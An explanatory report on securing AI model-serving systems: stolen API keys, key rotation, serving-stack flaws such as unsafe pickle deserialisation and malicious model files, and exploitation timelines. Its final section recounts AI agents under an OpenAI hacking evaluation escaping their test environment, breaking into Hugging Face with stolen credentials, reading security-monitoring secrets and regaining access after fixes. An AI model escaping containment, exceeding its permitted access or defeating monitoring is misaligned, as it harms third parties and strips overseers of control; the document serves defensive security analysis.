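Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys to access its Azure OpenAI Service and generate sexual images, including images of celebrities without their consent. A stolen key can therefore link its rightful owner to illegal content as well as leave them with a large bill.

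By 2026, reselling model access had become a business. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", which sell cheap access to many companies' models, often through Chinese-language marketplaces. Most run on a few open-source programs that handle billing, choose a model and switch between the real keys, so revoking one stolen key may not interrupt the service. Some buyers have ordinary uses in mind, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of such resellers, attributes their demand to high prices and to AI companies' refusal to serve certain countries. Buyers also risk the reseller reading their prompts or quietly substituting a weaker model.

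In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers had a leaked credential working in a transfer station within minutes, and charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) mentions a bill of nearly $1 million, which may be from the same case, and a software architect who was charged $25,000. It says resellers sometimes offer discounts of 70% to 90%. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key. Unit 42's parent company and Okta both sell protection against such theft and had an incentive to pick striking cases, so these cases show how large losses can get but not how large they typically are.

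Unit 42 advises customers to replace permanent keys with short-term tokens, set spending limits and, where the provider allows it, accept requests only from their own networks. A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft. With a limit of $500 a day, a thief who has the key for 15 days can run up at most $7,500 in charges.

Issuing, rotating and revoking keys protects a model server only if the server requires authentication. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that searched the internet for exposed or weakly protected model servers and sold access to them.

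### Is scheduled rotation worth the trouble?

Many organisations replace their keys every 30, 90 or 120 days. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* reports that, in the test Help Net Security describes, attackers used some of Clutch Security's planted keys in under a minute. The company concludes that scheduled rotation no longer makes sense because it wastes effort and gives a false sense of security.

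Replacing keys by hand takes considerable effort. An operator with 200 keys on a 90-day schedule makes about 811 replacements a year, which takes about 400 hours at half an hour each. Each replacement can also cause an outage. GitGuardian says that teams copy keys into build systems, container images and several code repositories, and often leave a leaked key in place because they fear breaking something.

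*A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends that companies enforce a fixed rotation schedule. It argues that attackers rely on unrotated API tokens to keep their access after a break-in, because a token often still works after its owner changes the password. The paper presents the schedule as a design principle and doesn't measure how much it helps.

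In *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked secrets, reports retesting 10,616 leaked AWS keys on 10 August 2026. All had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still did. The 2,903 keys whose creation date it could read had a median age of five years, and only 13.7% of them had a newer key alongside. Truffle Security recommends a maximum age for keys, which it says would catch "the entire failure mode".

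Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks how soon the operator learns of the leak. If the operator revokes a key d days after it leaks, and d is shorter than the rotation interval T, the thief can use it for an average of

d − d²/(2T) days.

With a 90-day rotation schedule and revocation two days after a leak, a leaked credential stays usable for about 47.5 hours on average, compared with 48 hours without a schedule. Clutch is right that the schedule hardly matters in this case. If the operator never learns of the leak, the schedule reduces the exposure from an indefinite period to an average of 45 days. Its value therefore depends on how many leaks go unnoticed or unanswered.

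The evidence suggests that a great many leaked keys stay active. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues alerted owners, most of the keys still worked. AWS detects and restricts some leaked keys, but of the 7,590 working user keys that Truffle Security examined, 929 were under this restriction and could still log in. At least 112 of them had been restricted for three years or more. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* points out that an attacker can still do considerable damage with a restricted key. Revoking leaked keys quickly would be better than rotating keys on a schedule if it happened reliably, but often leaked keys aren't revoked at all.

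Truffle Security's data support calendar-based rotation less than the company suggests. Median spending on the accounts it could check was three cents in the previous month, and it says that the typical leaked key belongs to an abandoned experiment. Nobody is left to rotate such a key, but it would have stopped working on its own if the provider had issued it with a fixed expiry date.

Short-lived tokens from a workload identity are usually the best choice for programs inside a serving system, because they leave no permanent key to rotate. Some permanent keys will remain, such as those for customers and outside services. For these, an expiry date that the issuer enforces works better than a calendar reminder, and automated replacement removes most of the burden that Clutch objects to. The operator still needs alerts and a way to revoke a key within minutes, because a thief can do a lot of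 damage in 45 days.

Regular replacement also gives a team practice. A team that replaces its storage key every quarter knows which programs use the key and how long the change takes, so it doesn't have to find this out while an intruder is using the key.

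## Patching the serving stack

Patching depends on outsiders more than managing permissions and credentials does, because a serving system runs software from many suppliers, and some don't respond to reports of flaws.

### Who supplies the fixes

| Layer | Who supplies fixes | What an update interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (software built into the hardware) | Server and GPU makers, or the cloud provider on rented machines | The whole machine |
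| GPU driver | The GPU maker, often through the cloud provider | Every program that uses the machine's GPUs |
| Operating-system kernel | The Linux distributor or the cloud provider | The whole machine |
| Container runtime | Open-source projects, and NVIDIA for its Container Toolkit | New containers, sometimes running ones |
| Orchestrator | The Kubernetes project or the cloud provider | Scheduling, then each machine in turn |
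| Model server | The vLLM and SGLang projects, NVIDIA for Triton | Each copy of the server, which must reload the weights |
| Python packages | Each package's own maintainers | Each copy of the server |

On a managed cluster, the cloud provider prepares most of the updates down to the orchestrator. Whoever built the container image is responsible for the updates in the last two rows. For the law office, that is its software supplier. The supplier first has to know what it runs, and Google Cloud recommends tools that inventory the models, datasets and frameworks in a cluster.

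Shi and colleagues counted 146,000 lines of code in vLLM and 2.4 million in PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath it. vLLM had 31 flaws with CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws, and PyTorch had 18, though these flaw counts partly reflect how hard people have looked. vLLM also loads 244 shared libraries. Its developers made about 7,500 changes in a year, or 20 a day, so a release is already out of date by the time a team finishes testing it.

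### Why GPU fleets update slowly

Restarting a busy machine cuts off its users, so operators usually drain it first. The router stops sending it new requests, and once the running ones finish, the operator updates and restarts it. The model server then has to load its weights again before the machine can serve requests.

Suppose an operator has 100 machines with eight GPUs each and can spare five machines at a time for patching. If each round takes 90 minutes, patching the whole fleet takes 30 hours and loses 1,200 GPU-hours. More capacity is lost when a model is spread over several machines, because draining one of them stops that whole copy of the model. A training run can occupy hundreds of machines for weeks, and its owners will want to delay patching until a convenient point to save their progress.

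A release of vLLM requires a particular release of PyTorch, which requires a particular version of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which require a sufficiently recent driver. A fix in the model server can therefore force a driver update on every machine. If a team has put off driver updates, this can delay an urgent fix.

Even a successful update can change the model's replies. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In a common 16-bit number format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A new library version may add numbers in a different order, usually with much smaller differences than this. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can still change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the reply. Careful operators therefore update a few machines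 first and compare their replies on a fixed set of prompts, which adds to the delay in patching the rest.

### An unsafe method copied between model servers

A large model runs as several processes, often on several machines, which send each other messages. A Python program has to turn a list or table into bytes before sending it, and the receiver has to rebuild it, a step called deserialisation. Python's standard tool for this is pickle. A pickled message contains data and instructions for rebuilding it, and the receiver carries out those instructions, so anyone who can send the receiver a pickled message can make it run code.

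In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, a runtime security vendor, noticed that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled messages over the network without checking who had sent them. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that they then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it, in some cases line by line, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM".

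The projects chose different fixes. Meta and Modular removed the problem by replacing pickle with formats that carry only data (JSON and msgpack). NVIDIA added a cryptographic check of each message, which keeps outsiders out, but an intruder who takes over one machine and finds its key could still send messages that the others accept. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw, which doesn't help operators who keep using the old one. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

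A scanner that compares software versions with a list of CVE numbers misses copies of vulnerable code that have no number. According to Oligo Security, the copies in the unfixed projects had none. Oligo also found thousands of unencrypted sockets of this messaging system on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers.

On 4 February 2026, a researcher at Orca Security reported two places where SGLang unpickled messages from the network without authentication. He counted more than 20 uses of the unsafe unpickling function. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, tried to reach the maintainers, got no reply and wrote a patch itself. The details became public before the project had released a fix. Version 0.5.10 later closed both holes, according to CERT/CC. Only servers using certain features for images or for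 splitting up the work were at risk, so a plain, text-only server like the law office's was not.

In July, the same mistake turned up in another component. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that no patch existed on 16 July and that the maintainers had again not responded. Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more unpatched flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter meant to block dangerous pickle instructions, because the filter's list of forbidden items was incomplete. Another let an attacker copy all the model's weights from a server without API keys.

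SGLang's maintainers had started moving to msgpack, but the setting that enables pickle for internal messages was still on by default. CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off, disable unused endpoints and block access to the server from untrusted networks. An operator who already had the network rules described earlier would have been much better protected than one waiting for a patch.

### Flaws that an ordinary request can reach

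Firewalls help less when the flaw is in the part of the server that accepts customers' requests. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that started with a minor information leak and could let an outsider take full control of the server without logging in. One of the flaws meant a request could make Triton write data outside the memory reserved for it. *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of flaws in open-source software, lists 25.07 as the fixed version.

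Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two more memory flaws in Triton versions up to 25.06, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The researcher showed that an attacker could use them to crash the service remotely, and cited Wiz's work as evidence that such flaws can realistically lead to code execution.

A server that accepts images must decode them, usually with a third-party library. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-22778*, vLLM returned an error message containing a memory address when it received an invalid image. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make memory attacks unreliable, and this leak reduced the number of possible addresses from about 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a flaw in a video and image library to run code. Version 0.14.1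 fixed the vulnerability. Operators whose customers send only text could also have turned off image input.

Some servers fetch images from addresses that users supply. If the server doesn't check the address, a user can make it contact systems that only the server can reach, including the cloud's metadata service. This is called server-side request forgery. LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had such a flaw in April 2026, as did SGLang in July, among six unpatched flaws. Moving the server to a workload identity with narrow permissions limits what an attacker can get this way.

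Some attacks don't depend on a software flaw, so patching doesn't stop them. Ray, open-source software that spreads Python programs over many machines, is designed to run the code that users submit. If a cluster is open to the internet and doesn't require a login, strangers can submit code too, even if the operator has installed the latest version of Ray. According to Oligo Security, attackers in a campaign called ShadowRay used such access to mine cryptocurrency on victims' GPUs.

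### Model files that run code

Loading a model file can run code. PyTorch's traditional weight files, often with names ending in .bin, use the pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as weights. If a model server loads such a file from an unknown source, any code in it runs with the server's permissions before the first prompt arrives.

A safetensors file contains no instructions to execute. It starts with a plain list that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The numbers follow, and the loader copies them into memory. Operators still need to make sure the server accepts no other format. SGLang could fall back to unpickling .bin files when it updated weights from a model repository, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected.

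A model repository can also contain ordinary Python files, which describe how to run a new kind of model. Safetensors does nothing about these. vLLM has a setting, trust_remote_code, that determines whether to run them, and researchers have found several ways in which a malicious repository could run code even when the operator had said no:

- vLLM loaded some of the repository's Python code at start-up without consulting the setting, as Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* records. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes an earlier case in the code that loads configuration files.
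- Two of vLLM's own model files switched the setting on for parts of a model, whatever the operator had chosen, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*.
- One safety check used Python's assert statement, which Python skips in its optimised mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) explains that the check therefore disappeared on servers that ran in that mode.

The table lists the versions for the flaws in vLLM and SGLang. One of these flaws, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, is in how vLLM unpacked data from its API users.

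| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM: unsafe deserialisation of API input | 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM: repository code run at start-up | From 0.10.1 | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM: address leak through images | From 0.8.3 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM: operator's setting overridden | From 0.10.1 | 0.18.0 |
| vLLM: check missing in optimised mode | Before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |
| SGLang: pickled network messages (March) | From 0.5.5 for the image component | 0.5.10 |
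| SGLang: unpickling of weight files | Up to 0.5.15 | No patch on 30 July 2026 |

Operators who upgraded to 0.14.0 to stop repository code from running were still exposed to the overridden setting until 0.18.0. It is safer to assume that a hostile repository can run code and to control who can choose the model.

The signature check described earlier helps with that decision, but it doesn't prove the files are harmless, because a careless developer can sign a harmful file. NSA and its partners also advise operators to store a hash of each model release in a secure vault. The supplier can then check that the files it deploys are the ones it tested, even if the original developer didn't sign them.

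The agencies recommend scanning models for malicious content before deployment and inspecting downloaded models in a separate, secured zone before they reach production. A scanner that works from a list of dangerous instructions has the same weakness as SGLang's filter. Google Cloud suggests a different type, the open-source Activation Model Scanner, which compares a model's internal activity with a recorded baseline to detect changes made after training, such as a hidden trigger. This catches tampering only if the baseline came from a clean copy, so it is more useful to a company protecting its own model than to one that has just downloaded someone else's.

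### Compromised packages

Attackers can distribute malicious code through the same channel that delivers fixes. If someone takes over a package maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version, every system that automatically installs the newest version runs it. The code then has whatever access the model server has, as in Microsoft's 86-second case, and scanners don't detect it until somebody reports it.

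Gateways are an attractive target because one gateway may hold a company's keys for several AI providers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, among the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of the year. The report gives only the product's name, so the attacks could equally have involved a flaw in the running gateway or a malicious release. It also lists Trivy, a tool many teams use to scan container images for flaws, among the exploited security products. A scanner in a build pipeline can often read the pipeline's source code and credentials, so it needs the same care as the software it checks.

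The basic defence is to pin every package, including indirect dependencies, by recording its exact version and hash. The build fails if either differs. The team installs packages from its own mirror when it builds the image, and Google Cloud's Binary Authorization can then block any image that the build system hasn't signed. These measures don't stop a malicious version that was already in the mirror when the team pinned it.

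Many teams wait a few days before they accept a new version, hoping that others will notice first if it is malicious. This conflicts with the need to patch quickly. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine releases but install a security fix once someone has checked that the advisory is genuine and looked at what changed. A person needs to do this check because an attacker can label a malicious release as urgent.

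### From disclosure to attack

How much time an operator has depends on which flaws one counts. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first recorded exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that first evidence was 80 days, compared with 120 days in 2025. VulnCheck's full report gives the spread:

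| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 32% |
| More than a year later | 30% |

Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives a much shorter average time to exploitation from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Mandiant's estimate is minus seven days, meaning that attacks start on average a week before the fix or the announcement. The two companies are probably measuring different things. VulnCheck's figures include flaws that lay unused for years, while Mandiant's come from intrusions it investigated. Mandiant also uses an average, which a few attacks long before disclosure can pull down.

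Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that exploited flaws were the way in for 31% of the data breaches Verizon studied. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Channel Insider's *Dataminr* (2026). CISA now tells US federal agencies to patch a flaw within as little as three days if it is dangerous enough, for example because attackers already use it or can automate the attack.

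In VulnCheck's data, a team that takes 43 days to patch is later than the first attackers for at least 38% of exploited flaws, and a team that takes three days is still too late for the 23% that attackers used by the day of publication. The faster schedule therefore prevents the first attacks from succeeding for roughly one exploited flaw in seven. This estimate understates the benefit, because the first victim of a flaw is usually somebody else and each further day unpatched gives more attackers a chance. Isolation and narrow permissions still have to cover the large minority of cases that no patch could have prevented. The 30-hour rollout in the earlier example fits into three days if testing takes less than two days.

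Attackers can target AI servers within hours of a flaw's disclosure. GitHub published the LMDeploy flaw on 21 April 2026, and Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it on its decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes later. The attacker stayed for eight minutes and did more than confirm that the flaw existed. This is one case from a company that sells detection software, but it shows that a weekly patch meeting is too slow to protect any server that strangers can reach.

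Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the half-year, and attackers tried ten of them on VulnCheck's decoys. In Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, they collected credentials that were probably for model providers, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move to other systems. Neither of the two flaws they used was on CISA's public list of exploited flaws, so a team that patches only from that list would have left both open.

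### What AI-assisted bug finding changes

Language models can now search code for flaws, and opinions differ on whether this helps attackers or defenders more. Garrity followed 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped so far and that giving defenders access to strong models is more likely to help defenders than attackers.

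His data support only the narrower claim that a published flaw is no more likely to be exploited if an AI system found it. They can't show how often attackers use AI to find a flaw and keep it secret, or to turn a newly published patch into a working attack. Rapid7's *AI threats are here* (2026) says that AI-assisted tools are already shortening the time to exploitation, but Rapid7 sells security services, and the time could be shortening for other reasons. Rapid7 (2026), the company's report on 2025, found that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation had already risen from 71 to 146 that year.

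New CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers exploited about one flaw for every 37 published in late 2023, and one for every 71 by 2026. Patching everything equally fast therefore wastes more and more effort, and teams do better to start with the flaws on their servers that outsiders can reach.

Finding flaws has also outpaced fixing them. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published CVEs, and only one of those to an attack. More than 150 had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without publication. Garrity treats this as evidence of hype. Many findings may be trivial or wrong. When Trail of Bits' automated tools flagged possible problems in Triton, a person still had to establish that an attacker could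 use them. But some of the backlog may be real flaws waiting for a maintainer, and SGLang's maintainers didn't respond to CERT/CC about one. Sending reports faster won't help a project like that until someone has time to read them.

### Why retraining is not a patch

Developers can find and change the code that causes a flaw in a model server. When Meta replaced pickle with JSON, attackers could no longer put executable instructions in messages. A code fix can still be incomplete, as NVIDIA's first fix for its Container Toolkit was, but a researcher can then identify the case the developers missed, and they can fix it.

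If a law office's model sometimes reveals its system prompt when a user asks indirectly, no line of code is responsible. The developer can collect examples of such requests, train the model further on better replies and hope that it learns the general rule. This training changes many weights slightly. The model will probably reveal the prompt less often, but nobody can read the new weights and confirm that it never will.

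Testing gives only a statistical answer. If the model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At a million requests a day, a rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the tests, but an attacker will look for requests unlike those tested.

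Retraining can also make the model worse at something else. For example, it might start refusing to summarise contracts that contain the word "confidential". This is why NSA and its partners ask operators to re-test accuracy and performance as well as security after a change of model version. They also want operators to be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. For the law office, returning to the old model would bring back the old leak, so its supplier would have to choose between the two faults until a better version is ready.

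A downloaded open model can be hard to fix, because its developer may never release a corrected version and the supplier may lack the data and skill to retrain it. The supplier can still change the software around the model. For example, if the supplier removes passwords from the system prompt, the model can't reveal them, however a user asks.

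## How the controls performed in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models, datasets and small applications published by its users, tested all four controls. Hugging Face runs programs, called workers, that open uploaded datasets to show their first rows and make them searchable. A malicious dataset made one of these workers run code. Although the attack began in dataset processing rather than model serving, it is a fair test for model-serving systems because the workers ran in Kubernetes pods and held service-account tokens and cloud credentials, as many model servers do.

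The attackers were AI agents. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when they left a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests.

### How far and how fast

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company followed it on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). By then it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down by day:

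| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

On 11 July, a Saturday, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers. They took less than 13 hours to get from one worker pod to administrative access across several clusters.

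Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but failures do little to hinder an automated attacker. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of getting in is about 5% after 50 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent of each other. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion, quoted in Willison (2026), that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

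### Isolation gave way to valid credentials

The workers' containers confined the agents only briefly. One agent used permissions it found on a compromised worker to enter a more privileged workload, and from there it took control of the whole node. On 12 July, agents also started new pods in two connected clusters, and at least one of those pods had access to the host's files.

A stronger sandbox would have only partly helped. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, nearly every step after the first code execution used valid credentials or permissions that had already been granted. Running each worker in its own virtual machine would have made the node harder to reach, but the attacker could still have used a token inside the virtual machine to access the cluster.

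Hugging Face's network boundary failed in the same way. The company protected its code repositories with a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved machines. The agents found a VPN credential among the cluster's secrets, used it to connect an outside machine, and downloaded four private repositories.

Isolation held at Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. The agents took over a customer's application that didn't require a login and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal told OpenAI that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". This is limited evidence that the isolation could withstand an attack, because the agents already had what they needed inside the customer's container, and OpenAI doesn't report whether they tried to break out of it.

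Modal's other customers were safe, but this didn't protect Hugging Face because the captured container could still send traffic to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that companies should now expect attacks from agents that use them only as a shortcut to something else. The Modal customer fits this description. Operators should restrict outbound connections even from a small test server that they think holds nothing worth stealing.

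### Broad grants and one narrow one

The agents spread mainly because the credentials they found gave too much access. According to trackr.live, one production secret in Hugging Face's cluster held 136 keys, so permission to read that secret gave access to everything the keys opened. One was a credential for an internal connector that several clusters shared. The credential belonged to system:masters, so no permission check applied to it. According to Hugging Face, the agent became an administrator of two clusters within one second.

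OpenAI describes the result a little differently in its summary. It reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another, and says the connector's credential let the agent list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. In both accounts, a credential from a dataset-preview system led to clusters used for other purposes.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the escalation into twelve steps. In ten of them, an agent only read something, and in the other two it used what it had read to create a token. Delinea sells tools for managing privileged access, so it has a commercial reason to treat the incident as an identity problem, but OpenAI's account supports it on this point. Read-only access can be enough to take over a cluster that stores passwords as readable objects, even though it sounds harmless in a permissions review.

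In one case, narrow permissions stopped a separate agent, running on GPT-5.6, that had obtained the temporary credentials of a worker's machine. The credentials let it look up that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes refused when it tried to list resources more widely or read Secrets.

Hugging Face had limited the machine's credential well, but the refusal protected less than it might have because another agent used a compromised worker's service-account token to reach the connector's credential.

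OpenAI's own research systems had a similar weakness. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents stole credentials from a compromised worker there and used them to read 956 secrets, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

### Flaws with no patch, and one with

Installing published fixes could not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. They got in through two weaknesses in its own dataset-processing software, and neither company mentions an available fix that Hugging Face had failed to install. Both weaknesses let a stranger's content run as code, as pickle does in model files. A company can look for this kind of flaw by checking every place where its software accepts uploaded files.

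At OpenAI, the agents that reached the 956 secrets used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to get from a container to its host. That machine had not yet been patched, and a faster update would have closed that route.

OpenAI's experience also shows that one fix may stop such an attacker only briefly. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over an internal software server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt server. Willison notes that the supplier's release notes for a later version credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. An operator who had installed every available update on 7 July would still have had undiscovered flaws in its software.

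### Which credentials still worked

On 10 July, an agent found 14 access keys in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The keys belonged to users of the site, all 14 still worked, and the users' accounts could publish files there. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had also found and used six exposed keys. These cases are consistent with GitGuardian's finding that most leaked secrets stay valid for years. The company reports that 60.4% of the identities it studied held long-lived secrets.

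Revoking the 14 keys might only have slowed the agents down, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset. The production credentials mattered more: agents had shared the first of them with each other by 05:04 UTC on 11 July, and they were still using stolen credentials on 13 July. Shorter token lifetimes wouldn't have stopped the agent that forged a token with stolen signing material and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file.

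Hugging Face did better once it had discovered the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's storage service, and called to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already rotated two of them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes this call as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

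The credential rotation came too late to stop the theft, but it still mattered because the agents had left some of their material in publicly accessible places, where a stranger might have found a working credential weeks later. Hugging Face identified the attack within days, whereas GitGuardian cites an IBM figure of up to 186 days to identify a breach that begins with stolen credentials.

OpenAI was slower to respond when one of its own keys was stolen. On 13 July, agents stole the signing key of its internal software server. OpenAI had not noticed the theft, so it had not replaced the key six days later, when agents in a different run found key material that earlier ones had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again.

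### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face listed its repairs in its first disclosure, and OpenAI listed its own in the August report. Most of them correspond to one of the four controls:

| Control | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Workload isolation | Rebuilt the compromised nodes; stricter checks on what may run in its clusters | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code; two separate layers of network isolation |
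| Least privilege | "Additional guardrails", with no details | Controls to stop workloads from changing their own network limits |
| Patching | Closed both code-execution paths in dataset processing | Reported flaws to the supplier; regular automated searches for new ones |
| Credentials | Revoked and rotated the affected ones; began a wider precautionary rotation | Removed a credential that many research workloads had shared |

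Hugging Face's stricter checks are admission controls, which examine each request to create a pod before Kubernetes starts it. They can reject a request, for example because the pod asks for access to the host's files. This would make it harder for an attacker who can create pods to take control of a machine. The secret with 136 keys and the connector's broad rights did much to spread the attack, but the disclosure doesn't mention splitting up the secret or narrowing the rights. Hugging Face also advised its users to rotate their access tokens.

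OpenAI's new sandboxes should prevent a flaw like the one on 19 July from giving direct access to the host. They have two network layers, one in the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If an agent escapes its sandbox and disables the first layer, the second should still block its traffic.

Two layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a one in 100 chance of failing against a given attacker, and the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. A shared service that both layers let workloads use might also offer a way around them. If the chance of that is one in 500, the chance of an escape rises to about one in 476, almost all of it from the shared service. OpenAI therefore also has to isolate or replace such services, which it plans to do.

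Both companies also changed their alerts. Hugging Face now wants serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it worked this out in hindsight, and staff would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff traced it to one of these evaluations and decided that they didn't need to stop it. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

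### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything known about how the controls performed comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose own controls failed. Hugging Face has an interest in reassuring its users. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its statement that the agents accessed only five datasets among its customers' content, all apparently related to the tests. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that no critical data had been stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. That may be true of customers' data, but by OpenAI's account the agents also took private source code, production database credentials and dozens of keys to other companies' services, which most companies would call critical.

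The companies' accounts do agree on the main course of events, and outsiders have checked part of it. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' records without payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. Redwood Research says the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs, so the review provides no evidence that the new sandboxes and network layers work.

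Researchers have also found activity that OpenAI's report didn't fully describe. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, agents hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. The researchers saw no sign that the agents got in during this attempt. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity.

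Later coverage has added little about the controls. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (5 November 2026) repeats METR's estimate that about 700 agents took part, along with its warnings that the logs were incomplete and that AI agents helped analyse them.

### Old controls, or more of them

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques were mundane and only the autonomy was new. It recommends familiar remedies: least privilege, short-lived credentials, isolation of anything that executes code, and monitoring of machine identities. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a later review of the quarter's incidents by OWASP, a software security foundation. OWASP also recommends stronger network isolation and narrowly scoped credentials.

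OpenAI agrees that these fundamentals are "as vital as ever", but adds that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent controls for each purpose. It also wants AI agents to continually try to break them, because a configuration that was safe last month may have changed since.

The events inside Hugging Face mostly support SANS's view. Denying the worker's token access to the connector's credential would have closed the main route, and this doesn't require a new kind of defence. OpenAI also has a motive to stress how capable its agents were, since this makes its own failures look less avoidable, but a shared credential, an unpatched kernel and an alert that didn't stop the evaluation are ordinary lapses.

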